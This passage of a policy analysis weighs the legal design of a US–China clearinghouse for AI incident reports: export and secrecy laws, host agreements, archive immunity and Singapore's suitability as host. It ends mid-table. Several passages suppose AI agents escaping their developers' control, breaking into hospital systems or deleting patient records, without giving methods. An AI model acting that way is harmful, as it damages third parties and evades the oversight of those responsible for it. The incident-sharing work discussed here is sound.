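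Chinese agencies can also demand copies. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when police or state-security bodies lawfully seek data, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. Chinese authorities may remain interested in a company after it moves abroad, as Chinese-founded firms in Singapore have found.

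### From San Francisco to Hangzhou

The laboratory in San Francisco has a full ten-field record and files the seven-field version, which omits the laboratory's name, the victim's name and the exact steps. The clearinghouse's server is in a third country.

| Step | Permission needed | Who could demand a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the full record | None among Americans; possibly a licence before a Chinese colleague reads it | American courts, regulators and congressional committees |
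| The laboratory sends seven fields to the server | Probably none; a licence if they still contain controlled technology that no exclusion covers | Host authorities, unless the host agreement prevents it; American prosecutors, if an American cloud company can read the files |
| A Chinese staff member reads the report | The same as for sending it to China | Chinese agencies could press the staff member |
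| A Hangzhou laboratory receives it | Probably none for most companies; a licence for technology sent to one on the Entity List | Chinese regulators, police and state-security bodies |

When an American laboratory's report is sent to Chinese engineers, it inevitably comes within reach of the Chinese state. The host can still keep the laboratory's identity and any follow-up correspondence out of reach, provided that its own protection holds. The laboratory should therefore assume that Chinese officials will read whatever it files.

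### From Hangzhou to San Francisco

A Hangzhou laboratory files the same seven fields about an escape of its own agent.

| Step | Permission needed | Who could demand a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the full record | None | The CAC, police and state-security bodies |
| The laboratory checks the seven fields | A ruling from the relevant agency, if they might contain secrets or important data | The same bodies |
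| It sends them to the server | CAC assessment for important data; an export licence for controlled technology | Host authorities and American prosecutors, as above |
| An American staff member reads the report | None beyond the original approval, if that covers foreign staff | American courts, if the staff member has no immunity |
| A San Francisco laboratory receives it | Chinese approval that also covers onward transfer, where approval was needed | American courts, regulators, congressional committees and private plaintiffs |

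If the American laboratory's agent later causes damage in the way the Hangzhou report described, a private plaintiff could request the report to prove that the laboratory had been warned. Some American laboratories might therefore prefer not to receive warnings they can't act on quickly. Fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to remain ignorant of a fault, but company lawyers do give this kind of advice.

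Chinese depositors face more checks before they file a report, and individuals in China may face much harsher penalties than those in the United States. More outsiders can demand a report after an American depositor files it. Identical rules for both depositors could therefore leave one much more exposed than the other.

### What a licence or an agreement could change

The nationality rule for American technology and the Chinese secrecy laws would apply whether the clearinghouse were in Geneva, Singapore or a UN building. No host can take a laboratory's own records or employees out of the laboratory's home jurisdiction, protect the copies that recipients hold, or stop either government from imposing a new restriction overnight.

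The Commerce Department could remove much of the difficulty under American law by publishing a licence exception for AI incident reports filed with a named clearinghouse. The exception would have to cover Chinese staff and recipients on the Entity List. A licence lasting several years would be almost as effective. Commerce could act faster by issuing a letter like the one that exempted Anthropic's trusted partners, but it could withdraw the letter just as quickly.

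China's CAC could state which fields are not important data and give standing approval for the rest. The agencies that banned sending unpublished flaws abroad would need to grant a separate exemption. The state-security authorities would also have to agree, because CAC approval alone might not reassure an engineer who fears an espionage charge.

The two governments could also agree that neither will use a clearinghouse report to punish the laboratory that filed it. Bessent's Treasury is well placed to raise this because it leads the AI talks and contributed to the November rule. But an American administration can make that promise only for its own agencies. Congress would have to act to protect reports from private lawsuits and congressional subpoenas, and a foreign laboratory could do little to enforce a Chinese promise against China's security services.

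These permissions need to be in place before the first incident. An American licence can take a month and a Chinese assessment can take longer, but a useful incident report should arrive within days. If every report needs its own approval, laboratories will mostly file material they could have published anyway.

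## Choosing a legal form and writing the host agreement

Even if both governments allow a report to be sent to the clearinghouse, how safe the report is there depends on the clearinghouse's legal form and its host agreement. The host agreement is the treaty or contract that sets the clearinghouse's legal status, immunities and duties in the host state.

### Four legal forms

| Form | Who must agree | A comparable body | What protects the files |
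|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty organization | The United States, China and the host, usually with their legislatures | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons: treaty opened for signature in January 1993, in force in April 1997 | The treaty, in every state that joins it |
| Unit inside an existing organization | The organization's governing body, and so other governments too | Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD: idea announced in December 2018, launch in June 2020 | The parent's immunities, if they cover the unit's work |
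| Private association or foundation with negotiated privileges | The founders, then the host government | Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria: founded in Switzerland in January 2002, American immunities in January 2006 | Ordinary local law at first, then the host agreement |
| Office of the host government | The host government | Britain's AI Safety Institute: taskforce announced in April 2023, institute launched that November | The host's own secrecy laws |

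These times are rough guides, because politics affects them more than legal form does. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, is a treaty organization, but it was set up quickly. Its charter dates from December 1955, and the U.S. Code's *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations* (2016) lists an October 1956 order granting it American immunities.

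A treaty organization would protect the files best, because the United States and China would themselves promise not to interfere with them. Drafting the treaty would be fairly easy. UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) notes that governments often copy the UN's conventions when they invite a new intergovernmental body to set up its headquarters. Getting consent would be much harder. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president who objects to "globalist" regulation of AI is unlikely to ask for one.

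A unit inside an existing organization could start with immunities that many states already recognize. But the head of the parent organization would normally decide when to waive those immunities, and other member governments might expect to influence what the unit collects, or even to see its files.

Laboratories could found a private association within weeks, but until the host grants it privileges, a local judge can order it to disclose its files, just as the judge could with any company or club. Whether a private body can get privileges depends on local law, such as Switzerland's Host State Act or Singapore's immunities statute.

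The clearinghouse could open quickly as an office of the host government, but it would then belong to one of the governments it most needs protection from. A minister could tell the staff to share a report with the security service, and a later parliament could rewrite the secrecy law.

The most practical choice is probably a private association that begins negotiating its privileges on the day it opens. It could exchange safety methods immediately. Once Washington and Beijing have given permission, it could also take seven-field reports, which leave out names and attack steps. It should refuse anything that identifies a laboratory until the host has signed the agreement and put it into law.

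### What makes an archive inviolable

The most important clause would make the clearinghouse's premises and archives inviolable, following the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946). The treaties and host agreements of most international organizations give the same protection, according to InterPARES Trust (2017), a research project on digital records.

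The convention has three layers of protection. Suppose an AI agent has damaged a hospital's computers, and the hospital believes the clearinghouse knows who built the agent.

- Section 2 gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity in a particular case. With the same clause, the hospital could not sue the clearinghouse.
- Section 3 makes the premises inviolable and protects property from search and confiscation, "by whomsoever held". Police could not carry off the server.
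- Section 4 makes the archives inviolable, along with all documents "belonging to it or held by it", wherever they are. If the hospital sued a laboratory instead, the judge could not order the clearinghouse to produce the report.

Lawyers have disputed whether "inviolable" covers an order to produce documents. In *World Bank Group v. Wallace*, a Canadian corruption case, the bank's investigators had shared information with the police, and the accused challenged the wiretaps that followed and asked the court for the bank's records. Law Times' *Partial voluntary disclosure of documents did not amount to waiver of immunity* reports that the trial judge granted the request. He held that the records were not archives, that inviolability covered search and seizure but not production, and that the bank had given up its immunity by helping the police.

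The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously overturned him in April 2016. Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court Sustains Protections for World Bank Information Sharing* explains that the records stayed immune even though the police had relied on related information from the bank. This is reassuring for a body whose job is to pass on part of what it knows. But the bank had to go to the country's highest court to win. A host agreement can avoid that argument by adding the words "including orders to produce or describe documents".

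### Functional immunity and waiver

The staff need protection too, because a court that can't get a file may ask an engineer what was in it. Functional immunity protects people from courts and police only as far as their official work requires. Under section 18 of the United Nations convention, officials are immune for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. An engineer with this immunity could refuse to tell a court what a report contained, but would not be protected after causing a car accident on holiday.

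An employee's immunity belongs to the organization. Section 20 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the Secretary-General "the right and the duty" to waive immunity when it would impede justice and the waiver would not harm the UN's interests. A clearinghouse needs a similar rule, because otherwise an engineer who sold reports to a competitor might claim immunity by saying the sale was official work.

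However, the power to waive a person's immunity should not include the power to open the archive. The director could decide whether to waive staff immunity, but releasing a deposit would require the depositor's written consent. In the World Bank case, the Canadian court went further and concluded that the archives' immunity could not be waived at all, according to McMillan's *Foreign Corruption*, a law firm's note on the case.

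The engineers' legal protection also depends on how they are employed. Under section 15 of the convention, a government's delegates have no immunity against their own government, but the section does not apply to UN officials. A Chinese or American engineer whom the clearinghouse hires directly would therefore have a better legal position than one whom Beijing or Washington sends as its representative, provided that the engineer's government has accepted the rules.

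### Cloud servers, phones and other people's copies

The 1946 wording covers a file on a rented server, because it protects documents wherever they are and property whoever holds it, but nobody can be sure that this works in practice. In *Managing cloud computing services in the United Nations system*, UN inspectors Flores Callejas and Dumitriu (2019) argued that digital data are a form of asset, so information stored by outside companies "should be subject to these immunities", which "may override" national rules. United Nations organizations replied that this was still uncertain because it had "not been broadly tested". The Joint Inspection Unit (2017) had earlier reported a warning from their legal advisers that cloud services could affect immunities.

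Despite the risk, UN bodies use the cloud. Flores Callejas and Dumitriu found that the UN system kept most of its data on the largest providers' public cloud services. A clearinghouse has less reason to take that risk, since its archive would be small and an unusually tempting target.

A warrant served on the cloud company under the CLOUD Act may come with a gag order, in which case the clearinghouse wouldn't know to claim immunity. The clearinghouse's contract should require the company to tell any authority demanding files that they belong to an immune body, and to pass the demand on to the clearinghouse. But a contract can't override a gag order, so the clearinghouse would still need to keep the encryption keys to itself.

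The convention protects experts on UN missions from seizure of their baggage and makes all their papers inviolable, but it gives ordinary officials no equivalent personal protection, which leaves their phones and laptops vulnerable. A UN document on an official's private phone is still a UN document, but the police may seize the phone and read its contents before anyone can make that argument. The clearinghouse should issue its own devices and let staff read reports on them without storing copies. The host agreement should also give every employee the protection that the UN gives its experts.

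No clause can protect the depositor's original, but the clearinghouse could keep ownership of the copies it sends out and lend them to the recipients, so that they remain documents "belonging to it". That might persuade a judge in a state that has promised to respect the archive, though it would do little against a security service that the laboratory is afraid to refuse. The Canadian ruling helps less, but it lets the clearinghouse argue that the correspondence in its own files is still protected if a court forces one laboratory to give up its copy.

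### Courts outside the host state

A host agreement binds only the host country, so an agreement with Singapore would not bind a judge in California, and one with Switzerland would not stop British police from opening a laptop at Heathrow. Even the UN convention takes effect state by state, as each member accedes and makes sure its own law can carry out the terms. McMillan points out that the World Bank won its Canadian case because Canada was a member and had written the bank's immunities into Canadian law.

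The relevant US law is the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. It covers a "public international organization" only if the United States participates in it under a treaty or an Act of Congress and the President designates it by executive order. An Act that only funds participation meets the first condition, so a line in a spending bill could be used instead of a treaty.

A private foundation in Geneva or Singapore doesn't obviously qualify for the immunities that U.S. law gives international organizations. But Congress has made exceptions for bodies outside the usual definition, including the European Space Agency and the African Union (U.S. Code, *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*) and Hong Kong's trade offices (U.S. Code, *Extension of certain privileges, exemptions, and immunities to Hong Kong*). The International Committee of the Red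 Cross, a private association under Swiss law, has been on the President's list of covered organizations since 1988.

Designation under the Act would make the organization's archives inviolable and its property immune from search. Staff, including Americans, would be immune for their official acts once the Secretary of State had accepted them. But the President may limit these benefits, or revoke the designation for abuse "or for any other reason". Interpol received American privileges in 1983 without protection for its archives or against searches, which President Obama added in 2009.

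Immunity from lawsuits is even weaker, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019) showed. The IFC had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington over pollution, citing its own internal audit as evidence of poor supervision.

The Act gives international organizations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. In 1945 that immunity was almost absolute, but American law has since changed to let people sue foreign governments over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The IFC argued that Congress had fixed its immunity at the 1945 level. The justices held, by seven votes to one, that the immunity of international organizations changes with that of foreign governments, so the IFC was not absolutely immune. Justice Breyer dissented,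 mainly because he thought Congress had wanted to give the new post-war organizations broad protection.

The ruling has limited consequences for a clearinghouse. The Court contrasted immunity from suit, which can change, with the Act's fixed wording on searches. The wording on archives is also fixed, so *Jam* probably doesn't affect their protection. A plaintiff would also have to show that the lawsuit was based on commercial activity. Passing on warnings free of charge seems unlikely to qualify, but selling subscriptions or tests to American laboratories might.

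The U.S. Supreme Court also called the Act's immunities "only default rules", which an organization's charter can change. Its examples were the UN and the International Monetary Fund, whose immunities rest on treaties that the United States joined. A foundation presumably can't give itself more immunity in American courts by amending its bylaws.

All this concerns only one of the two countries. China would have to make a matching promise in a form that its courts, regulators and security services accept. Otherwise Chinese agencies could still press the clearinghouse's Chinese staff for the files.

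### Defining and defending the files

The agreement should define the archive as everything the clearinghouse owns or holds, and everything others hold for it, in any format and any place. A narrower definition, such as "documents kept on the premises", would leave out a backup in another city, a laptop at a conference and a report still stored with an outside mail service.

The definition should also name encryption keys, passwords, access logs and backups. Otherwise a prosecutor who can't demand a report might order the system administrator to hand over the key, or use the logs to identify the laboratory that filed the report. Sections 9 and 10 of the United Nations convention forbid censorship of official communications and allow the UN to use codes. The drafters were thinking of telegrams and couriers, so the host should confirm in writing that the right to use codes covers modern encryption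 and that its decryption laws do not apply.

The clearinghouse can use its other rights only if it is told about legal demands for its files. If the host promises to report demands only "where its law permits", a secret court order would override that promise. A stronger clause would require the foreign ministry to tell the court immediately that the files are immune. The clearinghouse would learn of the demand before anyone handed anything over, and would then warn the depositor. The duty to notify has to cover demands made to landlords, telephone companies and cloud providers, because investigators who know that the archive is immune will try them first.

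### Visas, emergencies and disputes

The 1946 convention requires states only to handle visa applications from UN staff "as speedily as possible". A host that took six months to process each Chinese engineer's visa and a week to process each American's could still claim to comply. The agreement should set a deadline, perhaps fifteen working days, and require the host to tell the clearinghouse in confidence why it objects to an applicant.

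No host will give up the right to expel a suspected spy, and it shouldn't have to. American law lets the Secretary of State end the privileges of staff whose presence is "not desirable", once they have had a reasonable time to leave. The clearinghouse could accept a similar power if the host agreed to quickly grant a visa to a replacement of the same nationality. Until the replacement arrived, staff from the other country would also lose access to the original reports.

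Hosts also tend to want access in emergencies, and firefighters can't wait for the director's consent. The agreement should presume consent only for fire or immediate danger to life inside the building, and forbid anyone who enters on that basis from reading, copying or removing files. A clause that presumes consent "in an emergency" is too broad. If an AI agent were out of control in the host's hospital systems, for example, the police could use that emergency to enter and copy the whole archive.

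The host could fairly complain if the clearinghouse withheld a warning that could save its hospitals. A separate duty to disclose would deal with this better than a right of entry. When a report shows an immediate danger to life, the clearinghouse would have to give the authorities the technical facts they need to stop it, but not the depositor's identity. Depositors should know about this exception before they file.

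Disputes need a forum because immunity otherwise leaves people with genuine claims, such as a cleaner with unpaid wages or a contractor with an unpaid bill, nowhere to go. Judges may sympathize with them and start looking for ways around the immunity. But if local courts hear these cases, a judge may need to read the clearinghouse's files to decide them. Section 29 of the UN convention requires the UN to provide its own ways of settling private disputes.

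The United States made a similar bargain with the Organization of American States, giving it full immunity from judicial process in exchange for assurances that it would provide other ways to settle disputes that could have gone to court. The clearinghouse could offer arbitration for contract and employment disputes, with arbitrators who have no power to order the release of a deposit. Disputes with the host should go to a separate panel, and the host should have to leave the files alone until the panel rules.

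### Funding and exit

A host that pays the whole budget year by year can close the clearinghouse by withholding the next payment, without breaking any promise. Fees for each report would discourage deposits and make the work look more commercial in American courts. Fixed contributions from several sources seem safer, as long as no contributor pays so much that its departure would close the office. The host should also exempt the clearinghouse's accounts from its own financial controls, as section 5 of the UN convention does, although this can't prevent a foreign bank from freezing a transfer. A separate account should hold, from the start, enough money to run the office for a year and then close it properly.

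That reserve matters because the exit clause will probably be needed when the governments are barely speaking. A weak clause leaves the parties to "agree on the disposition of the archives" at the end. If they can't agree, the files stay on a server with no staff to guard them, and they may have lost their legal protection too. Under the American Act, for example, a body stops being an international organization as soon as the President revokes its designation.

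The host should have to give at least a year's notice before ending the agreement, and the archive should remain inviolable afterward for as long as any of it exists. If the United States or China withdrew, its laboratories would keep the same rights over the files they had already deposited. Neither the remaining government nor the host could claim those files.

When filing a report, each depositor should choose whether the clearinghouse will return or destroy the related records, with destruction as the default. Return would move the clearinghouse's notes and correspondence to a place where the depositor's own courts and police can demand them. Destruction is also easier to carry out quickly. If the clearinghouse encrypts each deposit with a separate key, it can make every copy it controls unreadable, including backups, by deleting that key.

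A laboratory that asks the clearinghouse to destroy a report after someone has threatened to sue may appear to be destroying evidence, and a US court could punish it. The clearinghouse should instead delete reports on a fixed schedule, say two years after the last laboratory confirms a repair, and tell depositors the date in advance. Staff from both countries should carry out each deletion together and sign a record that omits the report's contents.

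## Singapore as host

Singapore's government has hosted American and Chinese AI researchers two years in a row to discuss safety, and AI companies from both countries operate there. Its ministers have called for countries to share reports of AI incidents, but they have not offered to host a US–China clearinghouse.

### Testing AI systems

Singapore's best-known tool for checking AI systems is AI Verify, a testing framework with free software. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, launched it in 2022. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, maintains it. Companies use AI Verify to check their own systems against eleven principles, such as fairness, robustness and human oversight. For some principles, the software runs technical tests, such as whether a lending model treats men and women differently. For the rest, the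 company answers questions about its procedures and documents its answers. A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests large language models.

Companies run AI Verify's tests on their own computers and decide who sees the results. This suits a voluntary scheme, but it means AI Verify has given IMDA little practice in protecting other organizations' confidential information.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, does work closer to what a clearinghouse would need. In a 2026 exercise, people from 14 countries across Asia-Pacific tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and weak protection across languages, according to the institute's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The institute and its South Korean counterpart have also tested whether AI agents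 can finish routine office tasks without leaking data. A clearinghouse would benefit from staff who understand such leaks, particularly if it used AI to sort its reports.

Since August 2025, Google and three Singaporean agencies have been testing agents that operate a computer, and they have published their findings as a white paper, according to *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026), from the Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts foreign investment. Singapore should also soon have more testers to hire, because the minister for digital development has announced a programme to accredit private companies that test AI (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). A clearinghouse in Singapore could pay one of these companies to repeat a laboratory's escape test on other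 models.

All this is good evidence of technical competence in testing, but weaker evidence that Singaporean officials can handle a laboratory's confidential incident report.

### How the Singapore Consensus was made

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research problems that AI scientists from rival countries agree are important. A committee of eight, including professors from Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, drafted the first edition from the International AI Safety Report and other published research agendas. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it after several rounds of comments.

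The first edition has three research areas:

- risk assessment, which means working out how likely and how severe a harm is
- development, which means building systems that behave as their designers specified
- control, which means monitoring systems in use and intervening when they misbehave.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities doesn't commit anyone to anything. Its contributors gave their own views rather than their employers', and they left out AI policy. Its value was partly political. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write it, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit earlier that year had left a false impression that people disagreed about AI safety.

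The second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, to those in the earlier edition because incidents over the previous year had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

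The list of contributors also changed. In 2025 it included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the only Chinese institutions on it were universities and research institutes. In 2026 people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined. This is probably the most encouraging fact about Singapore as a host, since these companies could be depositors. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which make some of China's strongest models, are not on either list.

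Neither list includes a US federal agency, but the 2026 list includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Washington may have been content to leave the meeting to companies and academics, but without its participation, the exchange provides little evidence of whether the US government would accept Singapore as a host.

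The 2026 edition supports the idea of a clearinghouse in general terms. Bengio and colleagues list shared incident reporting among a few priorities that matter in every area, and they hope to encourage information sharing "even among competitors where needed". They also call their text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

Singapore has therefore shown that it can bring the right people together and get them to agree on a text. But that text covered research priorities, and the participants worked largely from published material. Singapore has no public record of receiving and protecting confidential reports from rival AI laboratories.

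### A proposal to report incidents

Teo said the May meeting had led to offers of money for research on the Consensus priorities. The UN Development Programme also worked with IMDA and a local non-profit to connect the discussions with the UN's own dialogue on AI governance. On 24 September, after the summer's agent break-ins, Tan Kiat How, another minister in Teo's department, called for common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting. He wanted channels that "remain open, even when competition is intense", according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

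Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a more specific proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting that the leaders of Finland and Norway called. He suggested that interested countries start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. They would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong wanted to include near misses, as aviation does, and to avoid starting with "an elaborate new international architecture".

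This sounds a lot like a clearinghouse, but the reports would come from the governments and businesses that use frontier models. Wong complained that information about the models' safety comes from their developers, while users also see serious failures. A hospital could report that an agent had deleted patient records, but it could not tell an engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco why the agent did so, which the engineer would want to know.

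The pilot was also for "like-minded parties and countries", a phrase that diplomats rarely use for a group containing both the United States and China. The Straits Times mentions neither country among the meeting's participants and names no host for the pilot. If the pilot goes ahead in Singapore, it could give the government the experience it lacks, and laboratories could see how the government handles other countries' reports before they risk sharing their own.

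The September 2026 Business Times opinion article *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* suggests that Singapore take a bigger role by helping to develop ways to verify agreements to slow AI development. That would probably be a mistake for a clearinghouse in its early years, because a laboratory will stop filing incident reports if it thinks they might become evidence that it has broken an agreement.

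### Companies and officials from both countries

American AI companies have a large presence in Singapore. In a May 2026 announcement by Singapore's Economic Development Board, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to a partnership with the government, Google expanded its own partnership, and Nvidia announced a research laboratory. Chinese companies had smaller roles in the same announcement. Tencent and Ant International contributed case studies to Singapore's guidelines for AI agents, and the robot maker Unitree is taking part in trials in a new business district.

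Engineers from both countries already work in Singapore, and the government offers a visa for AI specialists, which helps Singapore meet the test of entry for staff of both nationalities. The Reuters report *Singapore emerging as neutral ground as AI firms navigate Sino-US rivalry*, published by AsiaOne, describes American firms hiring there to avoid visa problems at home and Chinese start-ups moving there to distance themselves from Beijing. It adds that many of these companies use Singapore to keep their distance from both governments rather than to connect them.

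AsiaOne also mentions a conflict of interest. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion fundraising round for Anthropic, so the host state would have a financial interest in one of the most likely American depositors. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably ask whether an account of its worst failure might reach its competitor's investors. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by barring anyone connected with GIC from its board and staff, and by refusing GIC's money.

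Official relations are more evenly balanced. Singapore holds a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* reports that IMDA and CAICT have finished comparing their countries' AI governance frameworks so that companies operating in both can avoid duplicate compliance work, and that IMDA's testing framework has been similarly mapped to the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A clearinghouse could build on these comparisons when it writes a reporting form, since American and Chinese engineers may use different names for the same fault.

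Ministers have a standard answer when asked which side Singapore is on. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI* (2026), Teo said that Singapore was "consistent in being pro-Singapore" and that its choices would sometimes match one country's and sometimes another's. Wong said much the same at the end of a visit to China on 21 November, when he told reporters he had recently had good meetings with both Trump and Xi.

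### Pax Silica and China's rival organization

Singapore has nevertheless joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative whose purpose worries Beijing. It aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. Singapore was one of seven countries that signed its non-binding founding declaration in December 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*.

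Signing the Pax Silica declaration does not prove much on its own, because it had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). But on 15 November Singapore also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which only ten governments released (Business Standard, *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*, 2026). Its signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating on "enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies" from undue access, influence or control, and plan a working group on AI security and resilience (text reproduced in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026).

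Beijing would have reason to ask what that cooperation might include. Suppose a Hangzhou laboratory describes how its agent escaped and mentions in passing that the agent was running on chips the United States doesn't allow China to buy. American export officials would want that information, and the government of Singapore has just said it values cooperation with them. The seven-field report has no field for hardware, but the detail could easily end up in the plain-language account. The laboratory should check the account for such details before filing, and the host agreement should forbid any use of the files to enforce export controls.

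China has invited Singapore to join its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Teo told Parliament on 9 September that Singapore was considering the invitation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). The newspaper also cites a Reuters report that Washington was preparing to tell a dozen countries that joining the Chinese framework would exclude them from Pax Silica. If that happens, Singapore may have to disappoint one of the governments whose acceptance the clearinghouse needs. Joining neither group would have been better, but since it is too late for that, joining both might be the next best option if Washington allows it.

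### Doubts in Washington

Although Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, Washington does not fully trust it with advanced chips. The day after the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department issued its rule on advanced chips, which requires licences for Singapore. American officials have long worried that traders use Singapore to get restricted chips into China. In February 2025 Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

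A critic in Congress could cite that case as evidence that Singapore is not secure, but it could equally show that Singapore prosecutes people who misuse its ports. Prosecutors charged fraud under Singaporean law, not a breach of American export rules. Singapore was therefore punishing dishonesty on its own territory rather than acting as Washington's enforcement agency, which is roughly how a neutral host should behave. Still, a customs problem with chips is weak evidence of how secure an archive of reports would be.

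Singapore's support for international AI rules may be a bigger obstacle. In September it joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding government oversight of frontier models. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and perhaps a new institution to set technical standards, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. An administration that rejects "globalist" regulation might see a clearinghouse in Singapore as the start of that institution. The clearinghouse's charter should explicitly bar it from setting standards or enforcing rules.

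### What happened to Manus

The American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up, after it moved from China to Singapore in 2025. China then imposed a travel ban on Manus's founders, according to a Financial Times report cited by AsiaOne. Another start-up, MiroMind, moved out of China and opened offices in Singapore, Japan and the United States. The Washington Post reported that Chinese authorities told the company not to send talent abroad.

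These cases contradict a common sales pitch for Singapore. Kerry Goh, an investor who has advised former Alibaba executives on setting up there, told Reuters that clients are reassured when a start-up's intellectual property is on the island and therefore beyond Chinese or American controls. The start-up's people are evidently still within reach of those controls, even if its intellectual property may not be.

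For Beijing, the Manus sale may have made Singapore look like a place where American companies acquire Chinese technology and talent. A clearinghouse that sends Chinese laboratories' technical reports to American ones could attract the same suspicion, even though it would also send American reports to China. Washington could conclude instead that Beijing still has power over Chinese engineers whose company is based in Singapore. An American laboratory might then worry about what a Chinese employee of the clearinghouse would have to reveal on a trip home.

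Singapore could fail the test of staff entry even if it did everything right, because it doesn't control who may leave China. The clearinghouse would need written permission from Beijing for its Chinese staff to travel to and from Singapore, and it should get that permission before it hires anyone. It would need the same permission in Geneva, but the Chinese authorities have a new reason to scrutinize engineers who move to Singapore.

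### An ordinary company under Singaporean law

Laboratories could register a non-profit company in Singapore within days, but the police and other authorities would have broad powers to obtain what it held.

Under the Criminal Procedure Code, police can order a company to produce documents for an investigation without a judge's approval. They can also search computers connected with an arrestable offence, meaning one for which they can arrest a suspect without a warrant. If the files are encrypted, the Public Prosecutor can authorize police to demand the key, and a person who refuses can go to prison.

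The Cybersecurity Act of 2018 is even more relevant, because an escaped agent that breaks into someone's computers has caused a cybersecurity incident. Officers investigating an incident can question people and require them to produce records. In serious cases they can enter premises, examine computers and take copies. If an agent attacked a hospital in Singapore, the officers would naturally turn to a local company that collected reports about escaped agents. The company probably could not lawfully refuse to cooperate by citing a confidentiality clause in its contract with a laboratory.

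Foreign prosecutors could try as well, since Singapore can gather evidence for them under its Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act. A victim who wanted to sue could ask a Singaporean court to order the company to reveal which laboratory had built the agent. Singaporean judges can make such orders against third parties that became involved in a wrong, even innocently. It is uncertain whether they would do so against a body that only received a report, but a laboratory's lawyers would not want to take that risk.

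The Personal Data Protection Act would give incident reports little protection. It governs how private organizations handle information about individuals, and most incident reports contain hardly any. It also exempts public agencies from its main duties, so if the clearinghouse were an office of IMDA, the Act would not restrict what the office did with the names of engineers who filed reports. The Public Sector (Governance) Act of 2018 sets rules for data that agencies hold and lets ministers direct them to share it with each other. Unauthorized disclosure by an official is a crime, which would deter leaks to newspapers but not sharing that a minister had authorized.

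### Getting immunity

The alternative is protection under the International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948. The President, who normally acts on the Cabinet's advice, can issue an order giving an organization immunity from legal process and making its archives inviolable, as a foreign ambassador's are. An order doesn't require a new Act of Parliament, so the protection could be granted quickly once the terms of a host agreement were settled.

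However, the Act was written for organizations whose members are governments, including Singapore's, so an association of private laboratories does not obviously qualify. This is a serious problem for the plan to start as a private association and negotiate privileges later, because in Singapore the association might first have to become a different kind of organization.

Singapore could get around this obstacle in at least two ways. Singapore and one or more other governments could become formal members of the clearinghouse, while the laboratories kept control of their deposits. The Act's wording might not require both the United States and China to join. However, the charter would have to deny the member governments access to the files. Parliament could instead pass a short law for the clearinghouse alone. That would take longer but offer firmer protection, since a later government can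 replace an order more easily than a statute.

The host agreement would not be enough on its own, because Singaporean courts apply treaties only as far as domestic law gives them effect. A promise in the agreement might not bind a judge if the order or statute left it out. An order may also grant some of the immunities in the Act and omit others. The clearinghouse's lawyers should therefore compare the agreement with the order or statute line by line before the clearinghouse accepts any report that names a laboratory.

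The table shows how the legal form would affect four likely demands. The last column assumes that the order or statute grants full immunity.

| Demand | Ordinary company | Office of IMDA | Body with full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
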